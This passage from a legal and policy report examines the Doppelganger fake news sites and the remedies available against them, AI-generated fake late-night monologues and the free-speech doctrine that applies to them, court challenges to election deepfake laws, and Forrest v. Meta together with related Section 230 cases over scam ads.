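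Because "trafficking" means supplying something for commercial advantage or private financial gain, a defendant could have raised the serious objection that these articles were free. Prosecutors could reply that the statute defines financial gain to include the expected receipt of "anything of value", and that SDA is a public relations company with government clients. But prosecutors can obtain a warrant without settling that argument.

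To carry out the seizure, the registry or registrar locks the domain so that nobody can transfer it, then points it to an FBI server that displays a notice. Ownership passes to the government only after forfeiture proceedings. The articles remain on the operators' server, and the operators can connect that server to a new domain.

CircleID found that only half of the seized domains, sixteen, imitated real news or information sites. That count is probably too high because it includes three domains that the FBI agent classified as the operation's own brands, and one of the supposed originals, a Ukraine blog, was itself a Doppelganger site. That leaves thirteen copies of real outlets.

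### What came back

The Digital Forensic Research Lab is an American group that investigates online influence operations. Its report *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures*, by Esteban Ponce de León, identified twelve new or restored websites, most of them online within 24 hours of the seizures. They had the same names as the seized sites but different endings, and shared Google Analytics account numbers with them. The operators had moved old articles across and kept publishing at about the same rate. All but one of the new sites used Namecheap, an American company that had unknowingly served the operation before.

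The sites that DFRLab named, such as 50 States of Lie and Across the Line, were invented brands, not copied newspapers. A copied newspaper may be even easier to replace. People reach a fake Spiegel article through a link and trust it because of the name at the top, so a change of address matters less than it does for an invented brand, which loses any regular readers who knew the old one.

The low price of domains also helps explain the quick return. In February 2023 an operator leased three for a total of $14.48, not counting website software. Renewing the Reliable Recent News domain cost $42.90, and even at that price, replacing all 32 domains would cost less than $1,400.

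The seizure may still have done some good, since it publicised the operation's methods two months before an American presidential election. DFRLab found no sign that the new sites were attracting much attention on social media, partly because X had suspended many of the accounts associated with them. But in November 2024 the research centre CeMAS (2024) reported that the campaign as a whole was continuing despite countermeasures. In March 2026 DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026) described a professionally managed network that had run continuously since 2022 and still imitated media brands on a large scale.

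### Why sanctions and indictments have little effect

Sanctions work best on people who want something from the country that imposes them, such as access to its banks or permission to visit. SDA is based in Moscow and works for the Russian government, so it doesn't need most of these things. The European Union sanctioned SDA, Structura, ANO Dialog and Gambashidze in July 2023, and the operation continued. In July 2024, more than three months after the American sanctions on SDA, an operator renewed the domain name of Reliable Recent News through Namecheap. A registrar that checks its customers against a sanctions list will not find a match if the customer gives an invented name and an invented street address in Oregon.

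Indictments have a similar weakness because Russia's constitution forbids extraditing its citizens. An indicted employee mainly has to avoid travelling to countries that might arrest them. Intermediaries are easier to reach but may know very little. American investigators interviewed the man whose cryptocurrency account had funded many of the leases, and he said he exchanged money for strangers and did not know where it came from.

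Publicity can even help the operators impress their funders. SDA's staff listed 15 publications about the operation, by Meta, The Washington Post and others, and wrote in the same document that Western countries were seriously concerned by its effectiveness. A contractor that has to prove its value to the Kremlin might use an FBI seizure in the same way.

The sanctions made the money-laundering theory possible, which gave the US government legal grounds to seize domains. They did not stop the people behind the sites from leasing new ones.

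### What a publisher can do itself

Publishers cannot use the money-laundering theory, but they have several other remedies. The costs below are approximate and, except for the court fee, exclude lawyers' fees. The time limits for the two domain-name procedures come from EU DisinfoLab's guidance for media outlets (2024).

| Remedy | Cost | Time | Possible result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
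| Complaint under the uniform domain-name policy (UDRP) | $1,500 for up to five addresses | Up to 60 days | Transfer or cancellation | Each new address needs another complaint |
| Uniform Rapid Suspension (URS) | A few hundred dollars | Up to 21 days | Temporary suspension | Clear cases and certain endings only |
| US suit against the domain | $405 court fee, plus thousands for lawyers | Usually months | Transfer or cancellation | Registrar or registry must be in the US |
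| Complaint to registrar or host | Free | Days, if the company cooperates | Loss of address or hosting | Company policies vary widely |
| Copyright notice to host | Free | Often days | Removal of copied material | Operator can move to another host |

The UDRP is an arbitration system that registrants of most web addresses accept as a condition of registration. The publisher must show that the address is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark, that the registrant has no legitimate interest in it, and that the registrant registered and used it in bad faith. A shop that sells mirrors, to use EU DisinfoLab's example, may have a legitimate interest in an address that resembles the name of The Mirror newspaper. A copied front page makes all three points easy to prove. The publisher also does not have to identify an anonymous registrant, which would be a major obstacle in an ordinary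 lawsuit.

At least two of the copied newspapers have used this kind of procedure successfully. Süddeutsche Zeitung complained on 27 September 2022 about a copy with the ending .me, and a panel ordered the transfer 45 days later, when the copy had existed for 85 days. Le Parisien acted much faster in December 2023, filing under a French version of the policy four days after somebody registered an address for a copy of its site. It won 56 days after filing and received the address 15 days later, when the copy had existed for 75 days.

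A successful complaint against one web address also leaves online any others that imitate the same newspaper. The FBI agent listed eight addresses that imitated Süddeutsche Zeitung, and the operators had leased them through three false identities. A publisher can combine several addresses in one complaint if the same person controls them, but false identities make it harder to show that one person does.

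Newspapers may also have recovered some of the domains on the FBI's list before the seizure. The agent noted that Süddeutsche Zeitung appeared to have taken over one of the addresses, and only one of the 32 domains imitated that newspaper. The .ltd copies of Le Monde and Le Parisien both moved in 2022 to Nameshield, a French registrar. Nameshield represented the two newspapers in other domain disputes, as WIPO's *Societe Editrice du Monde v. Gregory Baranes* and *Le Parisien Libéré, SAS v. Domains By Proxy, LLC / Fayssal Akkaoui* record. The agent attributed those transfers to the operators, but recovery by the newspapers seems a more natural explanation. If so, three of the thirteen copies the FBI seized were already harmless.

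URS is faster than the UDRP, but it only suspends the address for a time and leaves it with the registrant. It covers most newer domain endings and a few others, including .pw, the subject of the first URS decision, according to CircleID's *The URS Also Applies to These Top-Level Domains* (2017). Eight of the thirteen seized copies would have qualified under EU DisinfoLab's criteria. Le Parisien used URS in 2020 against a site unrelated to Doppelganger, and ADR Forum's *URS Default Determination* shows that the registrant was in default 17 days after the complaint.

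The Lanham Act allows a trademark owner to sue the domain itself when the owner cannot find the registrant or bring them before an American court. The owner must sue where the registrar or registry is located, and the court can cancel or transfer the domain but cannot award damages. This could work against a .com address, because the .com registry is in Virginia, but it would not have reached the .pm copy of The Washington Post. A publisher might also have to prove a bad-faith intent to profit, which is hard when the site carries free propaganda. The copied newspapers whose cases are public chose arbitration.

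Complaints to registrars are less formal than lawsuits and may have removed more sites than any court. The operators had used the four false identities in the affidavit to lease about 90 addresses, most imitating news outlets, and only 11 were still active when the FBI applied for its warrant. The agent explained that registries or registrars had taken down some of the inactive ones, while the operators had let others lapse. It is unclear how many takedowns followed a newspaper's complaint. More than 2,000 registrars each have their own rules, so a complaint that works at one may fail at another.

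A newspaper can send a copyright notice to the company that hosts the fake website. This works because the fake includes the newspaper's own photographs, text or page design. The newspaper does not own the invented article, but a host will often remove the whole page. If the host is in a country where such notices have little effect, or the operator moves the files elsewhere, the same address can soon be working again.

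Faster procedures would help. Murphy (2024) reported that WIPO, the UN agency that runs many UDRP cases, was introducing an expedited service with its own team and panellists. EU DisinfoLab (2024) suggested that registries give media trade associations "trusted notifier" status, so that their complaints are handled quickly. The associations would share liability for mistakes, which matters because a registry might otherwise shut down a legitimate news site with a similar name.

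### Fake clips with no domain to seize

By June 2024, copying news sites had become only one of Doppelganger's tactics, according to the German Foreign Office's *Deutschland im Fokus der pro-russischen Desinformationskampagne „Doppelgänger“* (2024). Other operations don't use a copied website. They put a broadcaster's logo on a short video and post it directly to social media.

One of these, which researchers call Operation Overload or Matryoshka, uses AI much more than the copied newspapers did. The research groups CheckFirst and Reset Tech counted 587 separate pieces of its content in the eight months to May 2025, compared with 230 in the year to June 2024, and attributed most of the newer material to AI tools. In one video, the operators took real footage of Isabelle Bourdon, a lecturer at the University of Montpellier, and cloned her voice so that she appeared to urge Germans to riot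 and to vote for the far-right party AfD. In February 2025, a video with the logo of the American entertainment channel E! News falsely claimed that the US government had paid celebrities to visit Ukraine. Elon Musk shared the video on X.

That video had no domain of its own, so E! News could not have filed a UDRP complaint and the FBI would have had nothing to redirect. A broadcaster can report each upload to the platform as trademark infringement, or as copyright infringement if the video includes its footage. Someone in Bourdon's position might have a claim over the use of her voice, but in many places only if that use was commercial. Either would also have to find and report any copies on other accounts. How quickly a clip is removed then depends largely on the platform. CheckFirst and Reset Tech found that Bluesky had suspended 65% of the operation's fake accounts there, while X had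 done very little.

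## Fake late-night monologues and the protection of free speech

American late-night hosts have the same problem as E! News, because their imitators also post straight to social media. Jimmy Kimmel, who presents a nightly comedy show on ABC, was on holiday in the summer of 2026 when AI-generated videos showed him joking about that week's political news. LateNighter, an online publication about late-night shows, found dozens of these videos on at least six YouTube channels. One, about Donald Trump dozing off at a funeral, got nearly 800,000 views in four days. Other fakes imitate Jon Stewart, the host of The Daily Show.

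These videos are harder to challenge in court than the ads for fake diabetes cures that Rajat Sharma complained of. They comment on politicians, which is the kind of speech American law protects most strongly, and they don't ask viewers to buy anything.

### Who makes the monologues, and why

A late-night host is easy to fake because he usually stands in one place and talks to the camera, and clear recordings of his voice are easy to find online. Hany Farid, a computer scientist who analyses deepfakes, said he can often make one from a single picture, fifteen seconds of audio and a script. He was speaking in WNYC's *Are you sure that Kimmel clip was real?*, an August 2026 report by the public broadcaster NPR. The fake Kimmel videos take even less work because Kimmel disappears after about ten seconds and the cloned voice continues over news footage.

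The thumbnails imitate those of the real show, which regularly posts clips of Kimmel talking about politics, so a viewer has little reason to look closely. Anyone who does will notice odd gestures, few jokes and no laughter. One script repeatedly called Todd Blanche, Trump's nominee for attorney general, a senator. Some commenters still thanked Kimmel, including one who was grateful for a video during his vacation. LateNighter could not tell whether these commenters were real people.

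Nobody has publicly identified the makers, and those NPR contacted did not answer questions about their motives. The YouTube channels list one another as collaborators, but they use at least five languages and also post unrelated videos, including Brazilian football highlights and Thai military dramas. LateNighter therefore says they look more like a content farm, a business that mass-produces cheap posts to attract views, than a political campaign. Farid suggested that the makers might have ideological reasons or simply want advertising money.

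Platforms pay some creators for popular videos, as PolitiFact noted in an article about AI-generated videos of weeping soldiers. At an assumed rate of $3 per thousand views, the funeral video would have earned about $2,400 for a few minutes' work.

### What the hosts, networks and platforms did

No host or network appears to have sued over the monologues. ABC and representatives for Kimmel and Stewart either declined to comment or did not reply to NPR. Someone removed the funeral video and several others from the same channel, possibly YouTube, ABC's owner Disney, Kimmel's representatives or the uploader. Within hours, another YouTube channel in the same network posted a new fake.

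TikTok, Google and Meta told NPR that they require labels on realistic AI videos and use technology to detect unauthorised likenesses, but their enforcement is uneven. WNYC reported that a fake Stewart monologue about the Italian prime minister had been on TikTok for more than two months without a visible label. Meta took down a page featuring a fake Kimmel after NPR sent the company an example. Platforms also removed a fake Stewart monologue about tariffs on India in 2025, according to Cracked's *Unauthorized A.I. Jon Stewart Bashes Trump, Representing Scary Future of Comedy*.

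ABC has particular reason to worry about these videos because Trump has repeatedly called for Kimmel's dismissal and the network is in a legal battle over free speech with the federal broadcasting regulator. Jed Rosenzweig, LateNighter's editor, fears that fake attacks on Trump could strengthen the administration's resolve. But ABC might find it awkward to sue over political commentary while defending its own.

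### When a fake counts as commercial

Louis Tompros, an intellectual property litigator, told NPR that fake late-night hosts fall into "a little bit of a gap in the law". Much of that gap comes from the commercial-use requirement.

The Lanham Act requires a connection with goods or services, which protects many critics who sell nothing. In *Bosley Medical Institute v. Kremer* (2005), an unhappy patient of a hair-restoration company set up a critical website at bosleymedical.com. The site sold nothing and earned nothing, so a federal appeals court held that the patient had not infringed the company's trademark. Another appeals court reached a similar result in *Radiance Foundation v. NAACP* (2015), where an online article distorted a civil rights group's name to attack its position on abortion. The website asked for donations, but the court thought those requests were too loosely connected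 to the use of the name. Someone who posts a single fake monologue for political reasons, without advertising, could rely on both decisions.

A channel that regularly publishes fake monologues and earns advertising revenue is in a weaker position. Entertainment can be a service even if viewers pay nothing for it, as with ABC's broadcasts of Kimmel's real show. The fakes also compete with his official clips for the same audience. The Lanham Act may apply even without revenue. In 1997 an appeals court in New York applied it to a political group that had taken the name of the organisation behind Ross Perot's 1992 presidential campaign. The court treated political organising as a service.

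Advertising revenue is less helpful to a plaintiff under the publicity statutes. Judges generally don't treat speech as commercial just because somebody profits from it. Newspapers sell advertising around political coverage, and ABC sells it around Kimmel's jokes. If advertising revenue were enough to make speech commercial, every politician Kimmel mocks could sue him for using their name and face. New York judges therefore recognise a broad exception for matters of public interest, and California's statute exempts news and public affairs.

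These exceptions are narrower for invented material presented as fact. The baseball pitcher Warren Spahn won a case under New York's statute in the 1960s over a biography full of made-up scenes and dialogue. Clint Eastwood sued the National Enquirer over an "exclusive interview" he had never given the tabloid. A jury awarded him $150,000, and an appeals court upheld the award in 1997 because the editors had knowingly misled readers into thinking he had talked to the Enquirer.

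Eastwood's case is a promising precedent for Kimmel, since a fake monologue also presents invented words as a celebrity's own. But Kimmel would first have to identify the people behind at least six YouTube channels, whereas Eastwood sued a well-known publisher.

### The parody defence and the *Rogers* test

Two hypothetical videos make the free-speech defences easier to compare. Both show a fake Danny Pell, host of the late-night programme *Pell After Dark*, joking that the president slept through a meeting. In the sheep video, posted on a channel called Counting Sheep, a very old Pell in pyjamas tells the joke to an audience of sheep, forgets the ending and falls asleep. In the deadpan video, Pell stands in his usual place under the programme's logo and tells the joke in his normal voice. Its channel uses thumbnails that copy the official ones. Both videos carry advertising.

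American judges often distinguish parody, which makes fun of the thing it imitates, from satire, which may borrow one thing to make fun of another. The sheep video mocks Pell's tired jokes as well as the president, while the deadpan video mocks only the president and uses Pell to attract viewers. The maker of the deadpan video would have a weaker parody defence, because a video can mock a president without imitating Pell.

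Makers of artistic works also have a special defence under the Lanham Act. In *Rogers v. Grimaldi* (1989), the actress Ginger Rogers sued over Federico Fellini's film *Ginger and Fred*, about two fictional dancers who had imitated her and Fred Astaire. The appeals court held that the Act applies to an artistic work's title only if the title has no artistic relevance to the work or explicitly misleads people about its source or content. Other courts extended this test from titles to the contents of films and video games. Judges can often apply the defence early, which spares defendants the cost of consumer surveys and expert witnesses.

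The Supreme Court narrowed the *Rogers* defence in *Jack Daniel's Properties v. VIP Products* (2023). VIP sold a squeaky dog toy called Bad Spaniels, which looked like a Jack Daniel's whiskey bottle and had jokes about dog mess on its label. The justices held unanimously that *Rogers* does not protect a defendant who uses a trademark to tell buyers where its own product comes from. In such cases, courts must apply the ordinary likelihood-of-confusion test. The joke still helps the defendant under that test, since people are less likely to mistake obvious ridicule for the real thing.

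In 2025 the trial judge found that Bad Spaniels was unlikely to confuse anyone, but VIP still lost on a separate claim that the toy damaged the whiskey's reputation. The lawsuit had begun more than ten years earlier.

The sheep video would probably still qualify for protection under *Rogers*. The channel has its own name, Pell is the subject of the joke, and nothing suggests that he made the video. If the maker had called the channel *Pell After Dork* and given it a matching logo, *Rogers* might not apply. The maker would probably still win on likelihood of confusion, but only after a much more expensive case.

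The deadpan video uses Pell's name and logo to tell viewers who made it, so its maker probably could not use *Rogers* at all. Pell's lawyers could point to the close copying and to any comments from real people thanking him. The maker might argue that the channel's name, which is different, identifies the source instead. If the judge agreed, Pell would have to show that the video was explicitly misleading, which can be difficult. In *Brown v. Electronic Arts* (2013), the retired football player Jim Brown lost his Lanham Act claim over a video game that used his likeness, because the company had not explicitly misled players about his involvement. Pell has a better argument, since the video makes him appear to address viewers himself.

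### California's transformative-use test

California courts apply a separate test to publicity claims, from *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001). An artist had sold T-shirts printed with his charcoal drawing of the comedy act the Three Stooges. The state's highest court asked whether the Stooges' likenesses were raw material for something new or the main substance of the work. It also considered whether the work's value came mainly from their fame. The artist lost because his drawing was skilful but literal. Two years later the same court protected a comic book whose villains were half-human worms based on the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter.

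The sheep video passes this test easily. The deadpan video is closer to *No Doubt v. Activision* (2011), in which a California appeals court refused to protect a video game with lifelike versions of the band No Doubt. The characters performed rock songs, the activity that had made the real band famous, and the fake Pell likewise does the real Pell's usual job.

The maker of a fake monologue could reply that the script is new. In *De Havilland v. FX Networks* (2018), another California appeals court protected a television drama that included an invented interview with the actress Olivia de Havilland. But viewers could see that another actress was playing her. The channels that posted fake Kimmel monologues would also struggle to show that his fame was not the main attraction, because their other videos cover unrelated subjects such as Brazilian football.

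### Jokes that depend on realism

The first video is an easy case because of the sheep, but much satire is funny because the imitation is good. In July 2025 the cartoon *South Park* ended an episode with a deepfake of Trump walking naked through a desert. Suppose the deadpan Pell instead praised a president he was known to detest. His regular viewers would get the joke, but other people might believe it. The realism that makes the joke work would also count against its maker under California's test.

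There is a good argument that deception about who is speaking deserves no protection. The people behind the fake monologues can criticise Trump under their own names, so a ban on impersonating Kimmel would not suppress any opinion. It would also protect Kimmel's speech, because viewers who cannot recognise a fake no longer know what he thinks. About a quarter of Americans regularly watch late-night talk shows, according to a 2025 survey cited by NPR, and Farid said many people get their news from these shows.

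The main objection to these remedies is that powerful people could use them to suppress ridicule. A politician whom Kimmel mocks can afford lawyers and has a motive to get the joke removed. An amateur comedian who receives a legal threat may delete a lawful video, because even a successful defence costs money. Critics of the NO FAKES Act, a proposed federal law on digital replicas, make a similar argument.

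The Supreme Court addressed this danger in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), after a magazine published a mock advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described having sex with his mother. Falwell could not recover damages for emotional distress, because readers could not reasonably have understood the advertisement as fact. That standard would protect the sheep video but leave the deadpan one open to a claim. The standard is less helpful for realistic satire, because reasonable viewers may disagree about whether it is real.

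### Election deepfake laws in court

Several American states have tried to draw this line in laws about election deepfakes. Much of the litigation concerns a mock campaign advertisement that Christopher Kohls, a conservative commentator, posted in July 2024. In it, an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video as parody, but Elon Musk shared it without saying so. California passed two such laws that September.

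The first, AB 2839, covered realistic fakes that were "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. Anyone who received such a fake could sue, even if it was a repost. Satirists could avoid liability by adding a disclaimer, but the disclaimer had to be so large that it would often fill the screen.

Judge John Mendez (2025), in *Kohls v. Bonta*, held that this law was unconstitutional. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, but found that the law restricted far more speech than necessary. It covered fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one, and it allowed people who had suffered no harm to sue. He wrote that a compulsory disclaimer would "kill the joke". The state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris video. The injunction stops California from enforcing the law against the plaintiffs,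 but not against anyone else.

Mendez suggested that a narrower law might survive if it covered lies about when or how to vote, or let only candidates who were actually harmed sue. He also noted that victims already had some recourse through claims for defamation, copyright infringement and invasion of privacy. This reasoning is encouraging for someone in Kimmel's position, because a publicity claim belongs to the person whose identity the fake uses and does not depend on whether the fake helps or hurts a politician.

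California's second law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes and to respond to users' reports within 36 hours. Mendez ruled that Section 230 overrode it and, according to Courthouse News, did not reach the free-speech arguments. MLex's *California election deepfake law permanently blocked by US judge* (2025) reported that he entered final judgment for X and the video platform Rumble in August 2025. Section 230 blocked a duty similar to the one the Delhi High Court imposed on Meta and Google in Sharma's case.

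California has asked a federal appeals court to reinstate AB 2655. The state argues that the law gives platforms no editorial discretion and therefore does not treat them as publishers. Kurtzberg, Abrams and colleagues (2026) replied in *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* that taking away a platform's discretion is what triggers Section 230's protection.

A court also struck down Hawaii's law, which prohibited people from recklessly distributing deceptive media that risked harming a candidate's reputation or changing how people voted (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). Judge Shanlyn Park found in January 2026 that the law discriminated by content and speaker (The Washington Times, 2026).

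Minnesota's law has so far survived, although no court has decided whether it is constitutional. The law makes it a crime to share a deepfake shortly before an election without the depicted person's consent and with intent to hurt a candidate or influence the result. The deepfake must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe it. Kohls challenged the law together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared Musk's unlabelled post of the Harris video.

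In *Kohls v. Ellison* (Colloton, 2026), the appeals court refused to block the law while the case continued. Kohls had no standing to sue, because videos he labelled as parody were not deepfakes under the statute. Franson did have standing, since her unlabelled post arguably broke the law and there was evidence that a governor and a senator had found the video realistic. But she had voted for the law herself and then waited sixteen months before asking for an injunction against it.

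The same video was therefore lawful on Kohls's channel but possibly criminal on Franson's account. Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected that the word "parody" was in the title, not in the video, and that the statute makes no exception for labels. The appeals court declined to rehear the case. The case is now on hold for possible coordination with a separate challenge by X, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reported that a judge dismissed X's Section 230 argument. FindLaw describes X's free-speech claim as still pending, though also on hold.

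A label in a video's title can disappear when somebody reposts the video. Putting the label in the picture better protects people who share the video, but under Judge Mendez's reasoning, a state would find it very hard to require satirists to do this.

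## Forrest v. Meta: deepfake advertisements and the platforms that carry them

People whose faces appear in fake investment advertisements on Facebook have good reason to sue Meta, which earns money from showing the advertisements and is much easier to find and collect from than an anonymous scammer. Their main obstacle is the defence that Section 230 gives platforms.

Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, has spent five years trying to overcome that defence. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) summarises his complaint. Forrest said he did not use social media until 2014, when he found Facebook pages impersonating him. At Meta's urging he opened a verified page, and the company took down some of the fakes. In 2019 he learned of advertisements in which he seemed to endorse cryptocurrency and other investments.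 Some included deepfake videos, and others quoted imaginary investors who claimed to have turned $250 into millions within months.

Forrest paid for an investigation that traced the advertisers to locations outside the United States, including Eastern Europe and Southeast Asia. Some Australians who believed the advertisements lost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In May 2019 a senior Meta executive offered Forrest a "direct line" for reporting the advertisements, and Meta's lawyers later wrote that the company had adjusted its detection systems. Forrest says the advertisements kept appearing.

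Forrest sued in a California state court in September 2021. The court dismissed the complaint in 2022, mainly because of Section 230, according to Goldman's *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads*. Forrest amended the complaint, and Meta moved the case to federal court that June. The case then made no progress until November 2023 while he pursued a private criminal prosecution of Facebook in Australia.

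Forrest's main claim is for misappropriation of his name and likeness under California's common-law right of publicity. On 17 June 2024, Judge P. Casey Pitts let that claim and a negligence claim go forward. He dismissed the claims for failure to warn and unjust enrichment but allowed Forrest to rewrite them. He also dismissed a request for a declaration about Section 230 because the other claims would settle the point. Forrest had agreed to drop a sixth claim, about Meta's promises to him.

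### When an advertising tool makes the platform a co-author

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. A website is therefore generally not liable for carrying a fraudulent endorsement, even though a newspaper may be liable for printing the same one. The protection covers paid advertisements as well as ordinary posts.

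Forrest first argued that Section 230 could not apply because everything he complained of happened outside the United States. Judge Pitts disagreed because the statute limits liability in American courts, so Meta can rely on it there wherever the advertisements ran. The judge also accepted that Meta's advertising business counts as an online service under the statute.

Meta still had to show that someone else had provided the advertisements. A service loses its protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content illegal. Forrest alleged that, to attract more clicks, Meta's software mixed and matched the pictures, video, text and audio that a scammer had uploaded. This tool was on by default and could turn still images into video. Another tool used generative AI to add music or 3-D animation.

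In the invented Tarn bulletin example, if a scammer uploads a photograph of Helen Marsh with the words "I doubled my savings", and Meta's advertising tool crops the picture and enlarges the text, Meta has made the advertisement more effective, but the scammer is still the only source of the lie. If the tool animates the photograph so that Marsh appears to speak, or writes a new sentence in which she recommends the scheme, Meta has contributed to the lie.

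Judge Pitts did not decide which side of this line Meta's tools fell on, and he noted that Forrest had not clearly alleged how they worked. But Section 230 is a defence that Meta has to prove, and at this early stage Meta could win on it only if Forrest's own complaint left nothing to dispute. Meta said Forrest's account of the tools was wrong, and a judge cannot resolve that disagreement on a motion to dismiss.

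The publicity claim was also difficult because Forrest had to show that Meta used his identity to its own advantage. Judge Pitts thought payment for advertising space might not be enough, since Meta would have charged for the space whoever's face appeared in it. Forrest replied that Meta earns more when people engage with an advertisement, and that they engage more when they recognise the person in it. The judge accepted this for the time being. The scammers chose Marsh because viewers know her, so she could make the same argument.

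### Opposite rulings on the same day

Judge Richard Seeborg of the same federal court decided two similar cases on 24 March 2026. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors had lost money on a Chinese penny stock after clicking on advertisements for private investment groups. The groups' apparent promoters included Kevin O'Leary, from the television programme *Shark Tank*, and a Bank of America strategist, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026).

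The investors alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates text and images from an advertiser's idea. Judge Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, reasoning that although the scammers had inspired the wording, it was "still the creation of Meta" (Goldman (2026), *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*). Rebecca Tushnet, a law professor, wrote in *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) that the ruling should worry many boardrooms. Alphabet, Snap, TikTok and X also use generative AI in their advertising products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk*.

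The plaintiffs in *Suddeth v. Meta*, investment professionals whose identities scammers had used, were in a position closer to Marsh's. Advertisements showed the name and photograph of John Suddeth, a Florida adviser, with fabricated quotations, and sent readers to a WhatsApp group where someone posing as him recommended a stock. The stock lost roughly 90% of its value within minutes on 29 July 2025.

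Suddeth and the other plaintiffs sued for false endorsement and violation of their right of publicity, but Judge Seeborg dismissed the case. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026), they alleged only that Meta's algorithms spread the advertisements to more people, and they blamed the scammers alone for creating them. Appeals courts had already treated recommendation and targeting as neutral tools for distributing other people's content, so Section 230 applied.

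The judge let the plaintiffs amend their complaint. In May, Meta asked him to dismiss the amended complaint too, as The Next Web reported in *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit* (2026). At a hearing in August, he called Meta's arguments "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

The two March rulings are consistent, but they differ because of what the lawyers wrote in their filings, not because of anything either side had proved. A victim sees only the finished advertisement and cannot tell which words or images came from Meta's software. The same tools may have been used on both sets of advertisements.

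The investors' success ended in June, when Judge Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* under a 1998 federal law that keeps large class actions about securities fraud from proceeding under state law. Goldman noted that the investors were in a trap, because if Meta had helped write the lies that persuaded people to buy shares, the case was about securities fraud. Another judge dismissed two similar cases in July for the same reason. The 1998 law should not block Forrest's case, because he is suing alone and did not buy anything.

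*Bouck* may still help plaintiffs in other kinds of cases prove what a platform knew. Meta said that software had reviewed the advertisements, so no employee had seen them. Judge Seeborg thought even a "cursory look" would have aroused suspicion, and he did not let Meta use its reliance on software to plead ignorance. Goldman objected that the judge had skipped the hard question of when a company knows what its software has scanned.

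There is a more basic limit to the co-author argument. Anyone can generate a complete deepfake with another company's software and upload it as a finished video. If Meta's tools change nothing that matters, Section 230 protects Meta in California however convincing the fake is. Meta could also switch off its generative tools for investment advertisements, which would reduce its legal risk without necessarily stopping a single scam. (Whether Section 230 protects a company whose own model generates the content is a separate issue.)

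### The missing records in Forrest's case

Forrest needs evidence of how Meta's tools changed particular advertisements to win his argument about them. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California described this as the central factual dispute in Meta's immunity defence (*Forrest v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, 2025). Forrest argued that only Meta had the information, but the judge found that Meta was entitled to see what Forrest's own investigation had produced, because he had relied on it to keep the case going.

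On 10 August 2026, Judge Pitts ruled that Meta had destroyed essential data or allowed it to be erased, according to the news agency report *US judge rules Meta hid evidence in Australian tycoon fake ad case* (B360, 2026). Meta said it had needed two years to find the data in its own systems, which the judge called "simply not credible". He found gross negligence but no intent to cause harm.

The lost data included records of how the final advertisements looked. Cyber Daily reported in *Get Zucked! Meta sanctioned over ‘gross negligence’ in Andrew Forrest scam case* (2026) that Forrest's lawyers had put Meta on notice in 2019, which gave it a legal duty to preserve these records. Judge Pitts ordered that a jury must treat each missing record as showing that Meta's tools helped create the advertisement. The order also bars Meta from arguing that Forrest needed its data to prove wrongdoing,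 and requires it to pay his fees and costs.

This helps Forrest a great deal, but a jury that assumes Meta's tools were used on an advertisement would still have to decide whether the tools contributed to the false endorsement or only to the layout. Meta may also challenge the instruction. Federal rules generally allow a judge to make a jury assume that lost electronic data was unfavorable to the party that lost it only if that party meant to keep the data from its opponent, and Judge Pitts did not find that Meta meant any harm.

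No jury has heard the case, and Forrest has not yet collected any damages. Few newsreaders could afford to take a lawsuit this far. In August, B360 reported that Meta would probably ask Judge Pitts to end the case on immunity grounds at a hearing before the end of the year.

### Where a newsreader should sue

A claimant may not need to prove that Meta helped create the advertisement if the claim falls within Section 230's exception for "any law pertaining to intellectual property". Federal trademark law clearly qualifies. A television newsreader brought the leading case on whether state right-of-publicity law also qualifies.

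Karen Hepp presented *Good Day Philadelphia* on the local station FOX 29. In 2018 colleagues told her that a photograph of her smiling in a convenience store, taken without her knowledge, was circulating online. A Facebook advertisement used it to promote a dating app, inviting users to "meet and chat with single women near you". Someone also posted it on the image-sharing site Imgur, and a Reddit user linked to it. No AI was involved, but the law would be the same if it had been.

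Hepp sued all three companies under Pennsylvania's right of publicity. The trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, but the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit revived the claim against Facebook in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). The vote was two to one (Rothman, 2021, *Third Circuit Holds that Newscaster’s Right of Publicity Claim can Proceed*).

Facebook argued that "any law" in the intellectual property exception meant "any federal law", because nearby exceptions mention state law expressly and this one does not. The majority thought this difference could equally show that Congress knew how to be specific and had chosen not to be. Facebook also warned that websites would face a confusing mixture of state laws. The majority answered that property rights help markets to work, and that people have less reason to build a valuable reputation if anyone can take it online. It noted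 that Hepp's reputation as a newscaster could make her endorsement valuable.

The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, had reached the opposite conclusion in *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007). Perfect 10, which published adult photographs, sued companies that provided hosting and payment services to websites it accused of copying them. The judges limited the exception to federal intellectual property law. They feared that immunity would otherwise depend on each state's definition of intellectual property, which would "fatally undermine" the protection Congress intended.

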